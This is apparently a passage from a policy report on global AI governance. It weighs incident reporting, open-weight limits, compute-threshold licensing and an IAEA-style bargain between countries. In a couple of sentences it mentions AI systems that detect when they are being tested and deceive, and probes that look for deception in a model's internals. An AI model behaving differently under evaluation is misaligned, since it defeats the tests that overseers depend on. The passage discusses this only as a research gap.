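| Incident reporting | Gives early warning, if the danger develops gradually | Outsiders learn what went wrong | Can reveal discrimination, if the rules cover it | Helps every government that sees the reports |
| Independent evaluation | Can find dangerous abilities before release, unless the system hides them | Checks developers' claims | Can compare errors across groups and languages | Helps countries that have testers or trust the results |
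| Disclosure duties | Help regulators, but some details aid misuse | Their main purpose | Let people challenge decisions | Let importing countries examine foreign models |
| Liability | Weak, because nobody could sue after extinction | Courts can order companies to release documents | Compensates victims | Weak if victims cannot sue a foreign company |
| Licensing above a computing threshold | Could stop a dangerous system before training | Informs regulators more than the public | Little, since small systems can discriminate | Spares small developers but may deter newcomers |
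| Limits on open-weight release | Keep dangerous models under their developers' control | Reduce outside scrutiny | Mixed: less abuse, but less research on bias | Make countries more dependent on suppliers |
| Chip controls | Could slow or reveal large training runs | Show regulators where computing power is | Almost none | Harmful if they exclude poorer countries |

Incident reporting and independent evaluation can help with all four aims, because several kinds of regulator can use the same information. What gets reported depends on how the law defines an incident. The EU's AI Act counts a breach of fundamental-rights law as a serious incident, so a hiring system that illegally rejects women could qualify. California's law on frontier models covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, but not discrimination. A UN system that copied California's definition would not require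 anyone to report the hiring case.

Developers can also use some technical methods for more than one purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes child safety, mental health, biological weapons and loss of control in one research agenda. It recommends filtering training data to remove both child abuse material and information useful for weapons. A developer could probably use some of the same staff and software for both.

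Child safety and loss of control still need different kinds of spending. The contributors consider the science of child safety comparatively mature, and say the field mainly lacks common standards, adoption by companies and safeguards that users can't easily remove. Researchers working on loss of control still need new methods for testing systems that can tell when they are in a test. A government could cover both in one programme, spending mostly on enforcement for child safety and on research for loss of control.

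Safety measures can also make a system less fair. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalised groups. For example, a filter might block a question about gay people's health because it treats a word they use about themselves as abuse. The model would still score better on a test that measured only toxic language.

Chip controls conflict most clearly with fairness between countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have given 18 allies nearly free access to advanced AI chips and capped sales to most other countries, including India, Kenya and Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, just before companies had to comply. The rule might have made it harder to build a dangerous system in secret, but Kenya would have had less access than Britain even though it had done nothing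 dangerous. Requiring every country to declare its large stocks of chips would be fairer but would do less to slow AI development.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models make users less dependent on a supplier and let them adapt the technology to local needs. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, developers in the global South have adapted such models to predict crop yields and help interpret medical images. Open weights also help safety researchers. One way to look for deception is to train a second program to recognise signs of it in a model's internal activity. Researchers with enough computing power can try this on any open-weight model, but they need the company's permission to try it on a closed one.

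But developers lose control of a model once they release its weights, and the Panel describes their ability to reduce misuse as "almost none". It considers closed models easier to protect but calls their developers' ability to reduce misuse "currently insufficient".

A company can't take back a model once it has released it openly, but it can keep the model closed now and release it later. This is a good reason for caution if the model might help someone make a biological weapon. It's a weaker reason when the likely misuse is minor, because delay also hurts people, such as patients whose clinic can't afford the closed version.

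*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a closed model became able to find serious flaws in hospital software in January, a model with a similar ability might become available for anyone to download between April and the following January. Limits on open release could give hospitals longer to repair their systems, but only if every country with capable developers applied them. If the United States restricted open release and China didn't, both health ministries and criminals could use the Chinese models.

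A reasonable compromise would restrict models according to what they can do. Before a model's release, an independent laboratory would retrain it for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it became. Developers could freely release models that passed. If a model failed, its developer could train it again without the dangerous material. The Singapore Consensus says that careful filtering of training data is currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

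If the new model still failed, it would have to stay closed, and poorer countries would need access on terms the company couldn't change at will. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote researchers who think open weights are probably essential to protect users from "a reversal in corporate strategy". A long-term contract would offer some protection too, but a small country might struggle to enforce it against a large foreign company.

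### How much should testers publish?

Transparency can also conflict with safety when evaluators find something dangerous. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a model can supply a missing step in making a pathogen. Publishing the questions and answers would prove the claim but also reveal the step. If the evaluator publishes nothing, the public has to trust a company with a financial interest in the result.

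To partly reconcile safety with transparency, software researchers usually report a flaw privately, give the company a deadline to fix it, often 90 days, and then publish. This approach is less useful for biological weapons, since nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly. It also can't protect people from copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded.

However, most people don't need the dangerous details. Voters need to know whether a model failed a safety test, who ran the test and what the company did next. A few specialists should see the full results, partly to check that the company isn't using secrecy to hide ordinary failures.

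Governments would still have to agree on whose specialists could see them. If only American and British institutes had access, every other country would have to take their word that a model was safe. The UN could accredit laboratories in every region, though each additional reader would make a leak slightly more likely.

### A licensing threshold in practice

A government could license the most powerful models and leave small developers alone by setting a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above 10²⁵ operations need extra safety measures, and California's frontier law starts at 10²⁶. Neither law requires a licence, but a licensing system could use the same thresholds.

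A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is six times the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in the model times the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training data. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from the same year, uses only 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

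Suppose a company in Nairobi adapts the Llama model to answer medical questions in Swahili by training it on another billion tokens. This would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/15,600 as many as the original training. One advanced chip running at typical speeds would need about 1,700 hours, which would cost around $5,000 at $3 an hour.

| Model | Training operations | Licence needed above 10²⁵? | Licence needed above 10²⁶? |
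|---|---|---|---|
| Largest closed models of 2026 | Probably above 10²⁶ | Yes | Probably |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Nairobi adaptation, new training only | 2.4 × 10²¹ | No | No |
| Nairobi adaptation, with Llama's training included | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |

The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by June 2025, and there are certainly more now. A threshold of 10²⁶ would probably affect only a small group of companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Outsiders can't be sure, because leading companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so a regulator would need the power to demand those figures.

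Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better than the Llama model on most of its tests, using less than a tenth of the computing power. Under a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, Llama would need a licence but V3 would not.

A fixed threshold would become less accurate over time. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2029. A developer could then build an equally capable model without coming near the higher threshold. The Panel also notes that developers are using more computing power while a model works on an answer, which a limit on training would not cover.

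The Nairobi company's position depends on whether the regulator counts training that someone else has already done. If only new training counts, the company is exempt under either threshold. If Llama's original training counts too, the company needs a licence at the 10²⁵ threshold, and a $1 million application would cost 200 times its computing bill. The European Commission's guidelines more sensibly treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing power. The Nairobi company would need more than 5,000 times as much computing to reach that level.

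But a criminal can remove a model's safeguards with very little computing too. Any threshold that exempts the Nairobi company would also exempt the criminal, so governments would need separate laws against dangerous modifications.

If the Nairobi company later trained its own large model, the cost of a licence could put it at a disadvantage to established companies. Governments could reduce this disadvantage by also requiring licences for existing models and charging fees in proportion to revenue. They could also fund a laboratory to test models from poorer countries for free.

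### Safeguards in return for access

Poorer countries will probably want something in return for accepting limits on AI. The IAEA is a possible precedent because it combines inspections with help for peaceful nuclear technology, such as radiotherapy for cancer patients. If a country breaks the safeguards rules, the agency can suspend its help and ask for materials and equipment back.

In a similar bargain over AI, a government would report incidents, license large training runs and keep unlicensed developers out of its data centres. In return, it would receive computing time, help with adapting models and a role in safety testing.

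The nuclear powers gained from the nuclear bargain because some of the other countries, such as Sweden and West Germany, could probably have built a bomb. Malawi has no prospect of building a frontier model soon, so the United States and China would gain little from its promise not to build a dangerous one. Its cooperation could still be useful, since a company avoiding a licence might look for a country with weak rules, and chip smugglers need countries to ship through. India and Saudi Arabia are building large amounts of computing capacity, so they have more to offer and might get better terms than countries that need more help.

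Inspectors would also have no clear quantity to look for. The IAEA plans its checks to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as the approximate amount from which someone could make a bomb. No number of training operations marks a similar threshold for AI, as the comparison between Llama and DeepSeek shows.

It is also unclear who would provide the access. Governments controlled most nuclear technology when the IAEA began, so they could promise to share it. Companies and other private organisations produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to the Panel. If Washington and Beijing promised access, they would have to pay or compel these organisations to provide it. The proposed Global Fund for AI could cover some of the cost, but only if donors funded it.

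Sharing technology can undermine the safeguards too. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium made in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A government could likewise use computing power received for medical research to train a model for cyberattacks.

An AI bargain would be easier to enforce in one respect, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas Canada could not switch off the Indian reactor from a distance. Developing countries already worry about this kind of dependence, so they would have good reason to refuse an arrangement that let one company or the US government make that decision. A council that included the recipients could decide instead, after hearing the accused country's defence. Open-weight models would give recipients more independence, but nobody could take them back if a government broke its promises.

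A bargain between governments would also do little for fairness between people. A government could keep all its safety promises and still use its new computing power to watch its opponents. Suppliers could make access conditional on respect for human rights, as the EU might want, but many members of the Group of 77 would probably see this as a limit on their freedom to set their own policies. The bargain could let individuals complain directly to the body that grants access, but the governments most likely to misuse AI would have the strongest reasons to oppose such complaints.
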